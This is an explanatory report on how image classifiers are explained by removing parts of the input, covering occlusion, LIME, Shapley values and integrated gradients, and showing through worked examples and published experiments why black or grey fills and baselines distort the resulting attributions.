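# Removing image features to explain vision models, and why black or grey masks distort the result

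## How removing parts of an image is used to explain a prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as Pomeranian, tennis ball or electric guitar. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters why a network labelled a particular photograph "Pomeranian". A popular way to find out is to hide part of the picture, run the network again and see how much the score changes. If hiding the dog's face lowers the score and hiding the sofa doesn't change it, the prediction presumably depended on the face.

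Every pixel in a digital image must have a value, so researchers usually hide a region by filling it with black or grey. This is a weakness of the method, because the network may react to the fill colour or the outline of the filled area, as well as to the loss of what was there, such as a dog's face.

### What a classifier computes

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. An explanation can target either the logit or the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, explains the logit, while many other researchers explain the probability. The choice can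 matter because the probability of "dog" can fall while the dog logit stays the same, if the logit for another class rises. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), logits suit a linear explanation better, since a linear formula can output any number, but they are further removed from the model's final decision.

For years, the standard design for vision models was the convolutional network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical example, small by current standards, trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, which are blocks of learned weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter multiplies the pixel values in one window of the image by the matching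 weights and adds up the products, then moves two pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. The output is a grid of numbers, which are high where the window resembled the filter's pattern. The network sets negative values to zero, keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, rescales the result and passes it to the next layer, whose filters work the same way. After five such layers, fully connected layers combine everything into scores for the 1,000 classes.

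Every step here runs over a complete grid. The filter's sum has a term for each pixel in the window, and no pixel value means "leave this term out", because every value, including zero, represents a colour.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolution, can classify images very well given enough training data. The network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector that represents the patch and its position. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each attention layer then updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using weights it computes from the tokens themselves. This average can be computed over 100 tokens as well as over 196, so the computation does not need the full grid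 of patches.

### The comparison with and without

An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a prediction. The obvious way to compute the score is to compare the model's output with and without that part. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) uses the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. The change in the output when the owner is removed indicates how much the prediction depended on the presence of a human, and removing the snout shows its importance in the same way.

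*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Covering the snout in a photograph with a grey rectangle doesn't meet this condition, because it adds a rectangle as well as removing the snout.

The classifier is a function $f(x)$ that accepts only complete images. A mask $M$ is the set of pixels or patches to remove. The comparison needs a second function, $F(x, M)$, which gives the output for image $x$ when the content of $M$ is absent. The removal method is the procedure that supplies $F$. Covert and colleagues require two properties of $F$ (they index it by the parts that stay, which is equivalent). First, it must agree with the classifier when nothing is masked, so $F(x, \varnothing) = f(x)$. Second, it must not depend on the masked content,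 so if two images are identical outside $M$, $F$ must give the same output for both.

The simplest removal method puts a fill in place of the hidden pixels. Given a fill image $r$, for instance a uniformly black one,

$$F(x, M) = f(\text{pixels of } x \text{ outside } M,\ \text{pixels of } r \text{ inside } M).$$

A constant fill meets both requirements, but they only rule out influence from the hidden content. The fill itself can still influence the prediction.

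### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a picture or just used its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The attribution of region $i$ is the drop in the score when that region is covered, $a_i = f(x) - F(x, \{i\})$. Plotting the attributions by position gives a map.

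One test picture shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "Pomeranian" at most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was in view. In a picture of a car, the probability depended most on the wheel, even though lettering on the bodywork had produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer. The map therefore showed a dependence on the wheel that inspecting the strongest internal feature would have missed.

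Occlusion takes little compute, with one run of the network per position. Its drawback is that it hides only one region at a time. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the label, hiding just one of them barely changes the prediction, so both get a score of about zero.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, dealt with this by hiding many regions at once, at random. Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It treats the classifier as a black box and fits a simple linear formula to its behaviour around one image. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the software does by default:

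1. It divides the image into superpixels, connected groups of similar pixels. The usual algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates and looks for clusters. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments an image gave roughly a hundred.
2. It flips a fair coin for each superpixel. Heads, the superpixel stays; tails, it gets a fill, either its own average colour (the default) or one colour for the whole image. It produces 1,000 such images.
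3. It runs the classifier on all of them and stores the scores.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from the pattern of heads and tails.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \,(y_i - \beta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ has a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every hidden one (plus a constant term), $y_i$ is the classifier's score, $\lambda$ sets a mild penalty on large coefficients, and $\pi_i$ is a weight that favours samples close to the original. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of superpixel $j$. Users normally look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

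A coefficient is easiest to interpret when all samples have equal weight. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, in this case, as the number of samples grows, $\beta_j$ approaches twice the difference between the average score when superpixel $j$ is visible and the overall average score. Because each superpixel is equally likely to be visible or hidden, this equals the average score with $j$ visible minus the average with it hidden. LIME thus makes the same comparison as occlusion, but averages it over random states of the rest of the image.

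Those random states are far from the original image. If an image has a hundred superpixels and each is hidden with probability one half, nearly every sample has between 35 and 65 of them hidden. The weights do little to correct this. The default formula gives a weight of about 0.98 to an image with a tenth of its superpixels hidden and about 0.50 to one with half of them hidden, but samples with so few hidden almost never occur. (Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of visible superpixels at random, which does produce some lightly masked images.) So despite the "local" in its name, LIME as people usually run it mostly explains how the classifier behaves on images with about half their superpixels painted over. The default fill also partly breaks the rule that $F$ must ignore hidden content, because a superpixel's average colour depends on the hidden pixels.

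The way an image is divided into regions also affects the explanation. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME with a black fill on a classifier of scanned documents and varied only how the page was divided. They measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of the regions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Quickshift superpixels scored 0.43, while boxes drawn around the printed text scored 0.93. Regions aligned with the text also exposed the classifier's reliance on identification codes, a shortcut that superpixels had often obscured. A plain four-by-four grid scored higher still on agreement, at 0.975, so part of the gain probably comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate. Some behaviour can't be explained by any division into regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where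 no single patch is responsible for the label.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In image explanation the players are regions and the payoff is the classifier's score. Write $D$ for the set of all $d$ regions and $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, that is, $F(x, M)$ with everything outside $S$ in the mask. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

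$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what region $i$ adds to the score when the regions in $S$ are already visible. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$ if the regions appear one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the score when region $i$ appears.

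Sarpong and Commey work through the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, replacing removed features with 0. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added second therefore brings the whole gain, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½. Occlusion would give each feature 1, for a total of 2, although the score is only 1. For the photograph with two dogs, the Shapley value is again ½ each, whereas occlusion gives zero. The Shapley values depend on the fill. Changing the fill from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ gives feature 1 nothing and feature 2 everything, even though the model and input are the same.

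Shapley values always add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, the score of the image minus the score of a fully masked image. Under a grey fill, $v(\varnothing)$ is the classifier's score for a blank grey picture, so the fill affects even the total. Only the Shapley formula satisfies this sum rule together with a few other conditions, such as equal credit for interchangeable features. Mucsányi and colleagues don't find this kind of argument convincing, because other methods are unique under other axioms and none of the axioms seems strictly necessary to them.

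Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every subset of superpixels. A hundred superpixels have about $10^{30}$ subsets, so the values are usually estimated from a sample. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, includes a version that uses LIME's regression with different weights, chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the regression covered every subset. The weights are largest for images with almost nothing or almost everything hidden, and the scores for mostly hidden images depend heavily on the removal method.

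Integrated gradients, another widely used method, adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a gradual path from a reference image to the real one, without hiding any regions. The user still has to choose the reference image, often a black one, to represent the absence of content.

### Three choices

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published methods differ in only three ways: how they remove features, which output of the model they examine, and how they condense the results into an explanation. These choices are independent, and the researchers combined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods. They classify some methods for images roughly as follows.

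| Method | Removal | Output examined | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | Score of the class | Hide one region at a time |
| CXPlain | Set to zero | Error against the true label | Hide one region at a time |
| Prediction difference analysis | Average over likely content, given nearby pixels | Score of the class | Hide one region at a time |
| RISE | Set to zero | Score of the class | Average score over random masks that leave the region visible |
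| LIME for images | Default colour | Score of the class | Linear model |

The zeros in the table may represent a shade close to mid-grey rather than black. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that practitioners usually subtract the average of the training images from a picture before feeding it to the network, so an input of zero is close to mid-grey.

This report is about the first choice, the removal method. It comes before the others in the calculation, because the Shapley formula, the linear fit and the simple difference are all computed from values of $F$. If those values partly reflect the network's response to the grey mask, neither a better summary nor more samples will remove that effect, since more samples only bring the average closer to what the distorted values imply.

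Removing a feature is easier in text than in images. A researcher who wants to know how the word "not" affects a model's prediction for a film review can delete it and run the model on the shorter sentence. Jain and colleagues contrast this with convolutional networks, which cannot take an image with missing pixels. To remove a dog's snout from a photo, a researcher has to choose a new value for every pixel it covered, and the network's filters process those values just as they process the rest of the image.

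## Why no fill colour is neutral

Black is a popular fill because a black rectangle looks empty to people. The usual argument for it comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients. They reasoned that people assign blame by imagining that the cause was absent, so an attribution method also needs an input that represents absence. For object recognition they chose a black image, because it contains no objects and the network gives it a score near zero. They acknowledged that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges.

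Later work often makes the same choice. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses zero for its comparisons because it is "typically considered a neutral choice", and *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models through concepts, uses a uniformly black image.

Black would be neutral only if it were encoded as zero, a zero input added nothing to the network's calculation even with the rest of the image present, and no important object were black. None of these conditions holds in general.

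### Zero, black and the bias terms

Zero means black in raw brightness values, but the usual subtraction of the average training image makes black a negative number. The experiments in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) use pixel values from −1 to 1, where black is −1. Setting pixels to zero therefore produces different colours in different software. True black is also a problem because a fully black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained models, according to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020).

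Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that changing how pixel values are encoded can change an explanation without changing the predictions. They trained a small network to 98.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in white on black, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for the same images with every pixel value lowered by 1, so that black was −1 and white was 0. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ holds its weights and the bias $b$ is a learned constant. The second network cancels the shift $m$ in the pixel values by replacing $b$ with $b - w^\top m$, so both networks give every digit the same scores.

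Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference image still produced different maps for the two networks, because zero was the background colour in one and the ink colour in the other. The maps agreed when the researchers used whatever value coded for black as the reference. But when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, and again adjusted the biases to compensate, the maps from a black reference image also changed, and the checkerboard showed up in them.

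The bias is also why a zero input isn't the same as no input. If every pixel is zero, $w^\top x$ is zero, but the neuron still passes on $b$. In the second MNIST network, an all-zero image produces exactly the same response as an all-white image does in the first.

Large classifiers also make confident predictions on blank images. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested images consisting only of fill. An uninformative fill should give all classes roughly equal scores, but for most of the fills they tried, the model confidently predicted particular classes. This weakens the argument from near-zero scores, because a network that confidently assigns a black image to another class will also score "elephant" near zero. Picard and colleagues conclude that what counts as empty depends on the model. They searched for images that bring a model's last internal features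 to zero, and the results looked very different from one model to the next.

### Covering only part of the image

Even if a fully black image were neutral, a black patch in a colour photograph might not be. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour responds to vertical edges. It gives 0 across even sky of brightness 0.7 and 0 inside a black rectangle placed on that sky, but the rectangle adds two strong edges, where the filter gives −0.7 on the left and 0.7 on the right. A fill of 0.5 would reduce the size of these responses to 0.2, and only a fill of 0.7, the sky's own colour, would remove them.

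Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed this in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they filled a square in the middle of a dog photograph with zeros, a bright line appeared along the square's top edge in the output of an early group of layers. They attribute the line to filters that respond to edges. Non-zero values also appeared inside a grey square after a few layers, as one would expect when filter windows straddle the border and layers add constants of their own.

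As more of each image was hidden, the network's accuracy fell more slowly with grey, the average colour of ImageNet, than with black. So some colours disturb a network less than others, but that doesn't make grey neutral.

### Integrated gradients and black objects

The most direct objection to a black fill is that many things are black, and integrated gradients shows the consequence clearly. Let $x$ be the image and $x'$ the reference image, which the literature calls the baseline. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

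$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ blends the baseline with the photograph, from the baseline alone at $\alpha = 0$ to the photograph alone at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens as $\alpha$ increases. At each stage the method takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with small changes in pixel $i$. It averages these rates and multiplies the result by the change in the pixel's value from baseline to photograph. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

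Averaging the gradient along the whole path helps because a network's score often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter. Along the path from 0 to 2 the average gradient is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full rise. In general the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

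The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ causes the problem. If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, this factor is zero and so is the attribution, however the network uses the pixel. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, the pixels of a black camera can't receive any attribution. Kavak and Wachinger call this "baseline blindness" and show it with a dark ski mask. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that the map for "killer whale" did not highlight the animal's black parts. They also describe a medical model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no importance for a patient whose blood sugar is zero, even though that level would be fatal.

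This behaviour follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent the absence of a feature. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that a feature already in its "absent" state should get no credit. But a black baseline treats black pixels as absent even in a photograph of a black ski mask, where those pixels make up the ski mask itself.

Other colours have the same problem. Suppose a model scores a two-pixel image with $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image is $(0, 0.9)$, one black pixel and one nearly white one. Because the model is linear, its gradients are the weights, so each pixel's attribution is its weight times $(x_i - x'_i)$.

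| Baseline | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the light pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| White (1) | −2 | −0.1 | −2.1 |

When the fill is black, the black pixel is irrelevant and the light pixel explains the whole score. Changing the fill to white makes the black pixel matter twenty times as much as the light one, which now counts against the class. The total in every row correctly equals $f(x) - f(x')$, but the comparison changes with the fill. The black row explains why the score is higher than for a black image, while the grey and white rows explain why it is lower than for a grey or white one. Nothing in the model itself makes one of these comparisons preferable.

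Occlusion gives the same numbers here, since covering a pixel with a fill of value $r$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r)$. With any network, painting a black pixel black leaves the image unchanged, so the score can't change. LIME is affected in the same way, because a superpixel that already has the fill colour looks the same whether LIME marks it as visible or hidden.

### Noise, blur and other photographs

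Since every constant colour has this weakness, Sturmfels and colleagues tried baselines that vary from pixel to pixel. They used integrated gradients on Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

Their most direct remedy was to set every pixel to the permitted value furthest from its real one, so that no pixel can match the baseline. In the two-pixel example, this baseline is $(1, 0)$ and the attributions are −2 and 0.9. This method treats absence as the greatest possible difference from the real value. But every pixel of the baseline now depends on the image, so the baseline contains a great deal of the information it is supposed to lack.

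Replacing removed pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph represents absence as a loss of detail, which seems natural to people. Blurring hardly changes a pixel in an even area, so the method favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.

Using uniform noise means assuming that a missing pixel was equally likely to have been any colour. Using Gaussian noise centred on the image means assuming that its value was near the real one. With either, some pixels will match the baseline by chance, so Sturmfels and colleagues averaged the attributions over many random draws. Both kinds of noise are also drawn independently for each pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar.

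The last option was to use other photographs from the training set as baselines and average over them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues had proposed this method, called expected gradients, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). A missing pixel takes the value at the same position in another real picture. They argue that this avoids forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant.

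That is too strong as a general claim. In a linear model, averaging the attributions over many baselines gives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}'_i)$, where $\bar{x}'_i$ is the pixel's average baseline value. This is the same as using the average baseline once. Uniform noise therefore gives the mid-grey row of the table, and a set of training photographs gives the same result as their average image. A pixel that has the average value still gets zero. With Gaussian noise centred on the image, the draws above and below cancel, so every pixel gets zero, apart from the effect of clipping at the ends of the brightness scale. Averaging does help with real networks because they aren't linear, but how much depends on the network.

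To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the top-ranked pixels and recorded how fast the logit fell. Training photographs and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring, which shows that rankings can change with the fill. In a second test, they blanked out a box at the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

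Looking at the maps doesn't show which baseline is best. The researchers altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top-left corner indicated the digit, and trained a network that relied heavily on that corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a more convincing map than expected gradients because it outlined the digit. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner. The researchers conclude without naming a best baseline.

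Later comparisons agree that black is a poor choice, but not on what should replace it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 ImageNet images, integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy (higher is better). Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 attribution methods on three sets of images and two types of network. In their deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels first, a black baseline scored 0.264 (lower is better). Expected gradients scored 0.174, a single image of Gaussian noise generated independently of the photograph scored 0.127, and an average over 16 such images scored 0.090. However, the test replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. Noise centred on mid-grey is much closer to that colour than black is, so part of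 black's disadvantage may come from the test.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, found that training photographs often exaggerate the importance of the background. They instead use only training images for which the network gives outputs similar to those for the image being explained. This again changes what the attributions explain. Many of the selected images may show the same kind of object, in which case the attributions explain how this image differs from similar ones.

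The best choice also depends on the type of data. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran similar tests on five tables of data, including credit card transactions and spam emails. Uniform noise, which had done well on images, often struggled to beat a random baseline, as did the example most distant from the input. Gaussian noise and averages over training data generally did well, though no baseline was best on every table. The researchers suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the distribution of the data.

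### Eight fills and a band-aid

Most of these comparisons concern integrated gradients, which blends the whole image with the baseline. LIME hides whole superpixels, so the shape of the hidden region matters as well as its colour. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tested whether a better rule for choosing the colour would be enough. They ran LIME with eight fills:

- the superpixel's own average colour, which is the default
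- the average colour of the whole image
- the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels
- black
- the median colour of the pixels at the image border
- the median colour of the superpixels at the image border
- the median of the neighbouring superpixels' average colours
- the median of all the superpixels' average colours

Some of these eight rules improved the explanation for particular images, but none ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel in a picture that the network classified as "band-aid". The gradients suggested that the band-aid did influence the prediction, and LILI, the researchers' version of LIME that fills the gaps with generated content, ranked it first. The example shows that all eight rules can fail on the same image, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose an image on which default LIME fails.

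Lindl and colleagues give two reasons why LIME can miss an important region. First, the fill may be so close to the original colour that hiding the superpixel changes very little. A plain beige band-aid filled with its own average colour is still a beige strip, and on skin of a similar shade, filling it with the colour of the neighbouring superpixels won't hide it much better. Second, the superpixel's shape may reveal what was there. A black strip with rounded ends on a finger still has the outline of a band-aid.

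A fill similar in colour to the object leaves that colour in the picture, and one that contrasts with the surroundings draws the object's outline, so it is hard to find a colour that avoids both problems. Switching from black to white lets a black ski mask receive attribution but prevents a white one from receiving it. Changing the colour therefore only moves the problem to other images, or from the region's colour to its edges.

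## How models react to the mask instead of the missing content

Training pushes a network towards sensible outputs only on images like those it was trained on. A difference between the training images and the images the network later receives is called a distribution shift, and an image unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. ImageNet photographs rarely contain dozens of scattered black squares, so when an explanation method feeds such an image to a network trained on ImageNet, little in the training determines what the output should be.

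### Lost evidence, erratic output and systematic skew

Jain and colleagues hid parts of a flatworm photograph from two networks. A vision transformer, which received only the remaining patches, still classified most versions of the picture as "flatworm" and one as "sea slug". The change to "sea slug" is justified, because some of the evidence for "flatworm" was missing and a sea slug is a reasonable guess from what remained. ResNet-50 received black squares in place of the hidden patches, and its predictions included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", which have nothing to do with the visible parts of the flatworm.

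Wrong answers like these can be erratic, with the network giving unrelated labels that change from one mask to the next in no pattern. They can also be skewed, with many different photographs assigned to the same few classes. Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for this skew, a systematic shift in predictions caused by how features are removed rather than by the loss of their content.

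The difference matters for methods such as LIME that average over many masks, because random errors partly cancel and a skew doesn't.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar, rather than becoming erratic, as researchers have often assumed. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. The constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on 55% cats and 45% dogs would move towards predicting "55% cat" for every image.

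Their explanation involves the bias terms described in the previous section, the constants that a network adds at each layer. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so these constants dominated the output. In the trained networks, the constants alone produced an output close to the best guess. The pattern had exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

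Black squares could well be another exception, because they produce strong signals of their own. ImageNet has classes for mazes and crossword puzzles, and a photograph covered in black squares clearly resembles both. A flatworm photograph masked this way looks more like a familiar picture of a crossword than a familiar picture of a flatworm.

### Why the content can't take all the credit

Let $F^*(x, M)$ be the score the model would give if the content of $M$ were absent and nothing had taken its place. The removal method supplies $F(x, M)$ instead. The measured drop in the score is then

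$$f(x) - F(x, M) = \bigl[f(x) - F^*(x, M)\bigr] + \bigl[F^*(x, M) - F(x, M)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content, and the second is the effect of the fill. Suppose the "flatworm" logit is 9 for the original photograph and 3 after a region is blacked out. If the logit would have been 8 with the region absent, the lost content accounts for 1 point of the drop and the black fill for 5, but the attribution map shows 6. Only the 9 and the 3 are measured, which isn't enough to separate the two effects. The fill can also raise a score, in which case the map understates the region's importance. All this holds whatever value one thinks $F^*$ should have.

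We can detect the second bracket without knowing $F^*$ by comparing two removal methods that hide exactly the same content. If the model responds differently, the difference must come from the methods. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this with text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed the same randomly chosen pieces of each sentence in five ways and compared the classifiers' accuracy. On film reviews, replacing the removed words' vectors with zeros made one classifier's accuracy up to 10 percentage points lower than using a placeholder that marks a hidden word.

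A fill effect does little harm if every painted superpixel lowers the score by the same amount $c$. Every LIME coefficient then rises by roughly $c$, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when the effect depends on location, for instance because black draws a stronger outline against a bright sky than against a dark coat. The sky's coefficient then includes the effect of the outline. The effect can also depend on the whole pattern of painted regions, in which case correcting individual coefficients won't remove it.

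### The experiments of Jain and colleagues

Jain and colleagues measured how large these effects were in networks of the time. They divided each of 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then recorded what two networks predicted as more and more patches were removed. They blacked out the removed patches for ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They had trained both networks on ImageNet, altering the images only by random cropping and mirroring, so neither had been trained on images with missing patches.

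They removed the patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first, and used the same order for both networks. A patch's salience was its average value in a saliency map computed from a standard ResNet-50.

With half the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions piled up in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The photographs covered the 1,000 classes roughly evenly, and the transformer's predictions still did. The researchers measured the pile-up with class entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of images whose top label is class $k$. It is about 6.9 when all 1,000 classes are predicted equally often, 2.3 when the predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, and 0 when every image gets the same label. As more patches turned black, ResNet-50's class entropy fell steeply in all three removal orders, while the transformer's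 stayed high.

In a second measurement, on individual images, ResNet-50's predicted label changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least salient patches first, while the transformer's label often stayed the same with large parts of the picture missing. If the first patches removed contributed little, losing them should rarely justify a new label, so the early changes suggest that ResNet-50 was reacting to the black masks. The researchers acknowledge that salience is only a rough guide to relevance, so some of these patches may have mattered.

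They also used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, to measure how closely the new labels were related to the original ones. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to its original ones. When the transformer changed its label, the new one was usually related to the old, as "sea slug" is to "flatworm".

The two networks differ in architecture as well as in removal method, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with black patches. It still did much better than ResNet-50 on all three measures, though not as well as when it received fewer tokens. The architecture therefore explains a good part of the gap, and the removal method explains some of the rest.

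The pattern appeared in many other settings:

- Three more convolutional networks (ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16) and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes all gave similar results.
- Filling the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel made little difference.
- A strong blur reduced the skew without removing it. It also left so much of the picture that people could roughly guess the label of a completely blurred image, so some of the improvement probably came from content that hadn't really gone.
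- The skew persisted for patches between 14 and 56 pixels wide, but it was weaker for the largest. It also appeared when the researchers blacked out 50 superpixels in place of square patches.

In another experiment, which looks more like practical debugging, the researchers trained networks to list all the objects in a photograph. They then removed the people from 21,634 pictures, leaving alone any area that also contained another labelled object. ResNet-50 was more likely than the transformer to change its list of the other objects. Some of this change may be legitimate, since a network can use a person as evidence for a nearby tennis racket, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

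### The same patches, removed three ways

Balasubramanian and Feizi later ran a comparison that avoids the difference in architecture by using ResNet-50 throughout. They removed the same patches by filling them with black, by filling them with grey, and by layer masking, their method of carrying the mask through the network so that each layer uses only visible values. The numbers below are averages from no patches removed to all of them removed.

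| Removal method | Accuracy, random patches first | Accuracy, most salient first | Class entropy, random patches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| Grey | 0.24 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Layer masking | 0.58 | 0.48 | 5.7 |

Within each column, the same content is missing in every row, so the differences between rows come from the removal method. With random patches, average accuracy was three times as high under layer masking as under black masks.

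Removing the most important patches should hurt a model's predictions more than removing random ones. It did under layer masking, but under black and grey masks, random removal hurt more. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares resembling a maze or a crossword, whereas the most salient patches tend to lie together and form one blob. With irregular superpixels, which don't make a grid pattern, removing the most important ones hurt more, as expected, even under black masks.

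The mask's colour can also skew predictions. When the researchers covered whole objects with black, ResNet-50 often labelled pictures of the prairie grouse "black grouse", and pictures of the bee eater "kite" or "vulture", apparently because it used the black area as evidence of a dark bird. Anyone who attributed the entire drop in the "prairie grouse" score to the loss of the bird would underestimate how much the network relied on the surroundings.

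### What the skew does to explanations

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the distortion also affects LIME. They used eight fill colours (black, white and six strong colours), made by setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value. For each image, they computed one LIME explanation per colour and compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of 20 patches drawn at random from 196 share about two patches on average, a similarity of about 0.05.

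For ResNet-50, explanations made with different mask colours agreed little better than random lists. Some of that disagreement was probably sampling noise, since LIME estimated 196 coefficients from 1,000 images. Repeated runs with a single colour would show how much. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because the masked patches were left out, so the colour never entered the calculation. This agreement shows that the explanations don't depend on an arbitrary choice of colour, but not that they are correct.

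The earlier results suggest why ResNet-50 did so badly. By default, nearly all of LIME's samples have about half the picture hidden, and ResNet-50's new labels were already unrelated to the original ones when 25% was hidden. LIME was therefore fitting its formula almost entirely to images for which the network's top label had little to do with the photograph.

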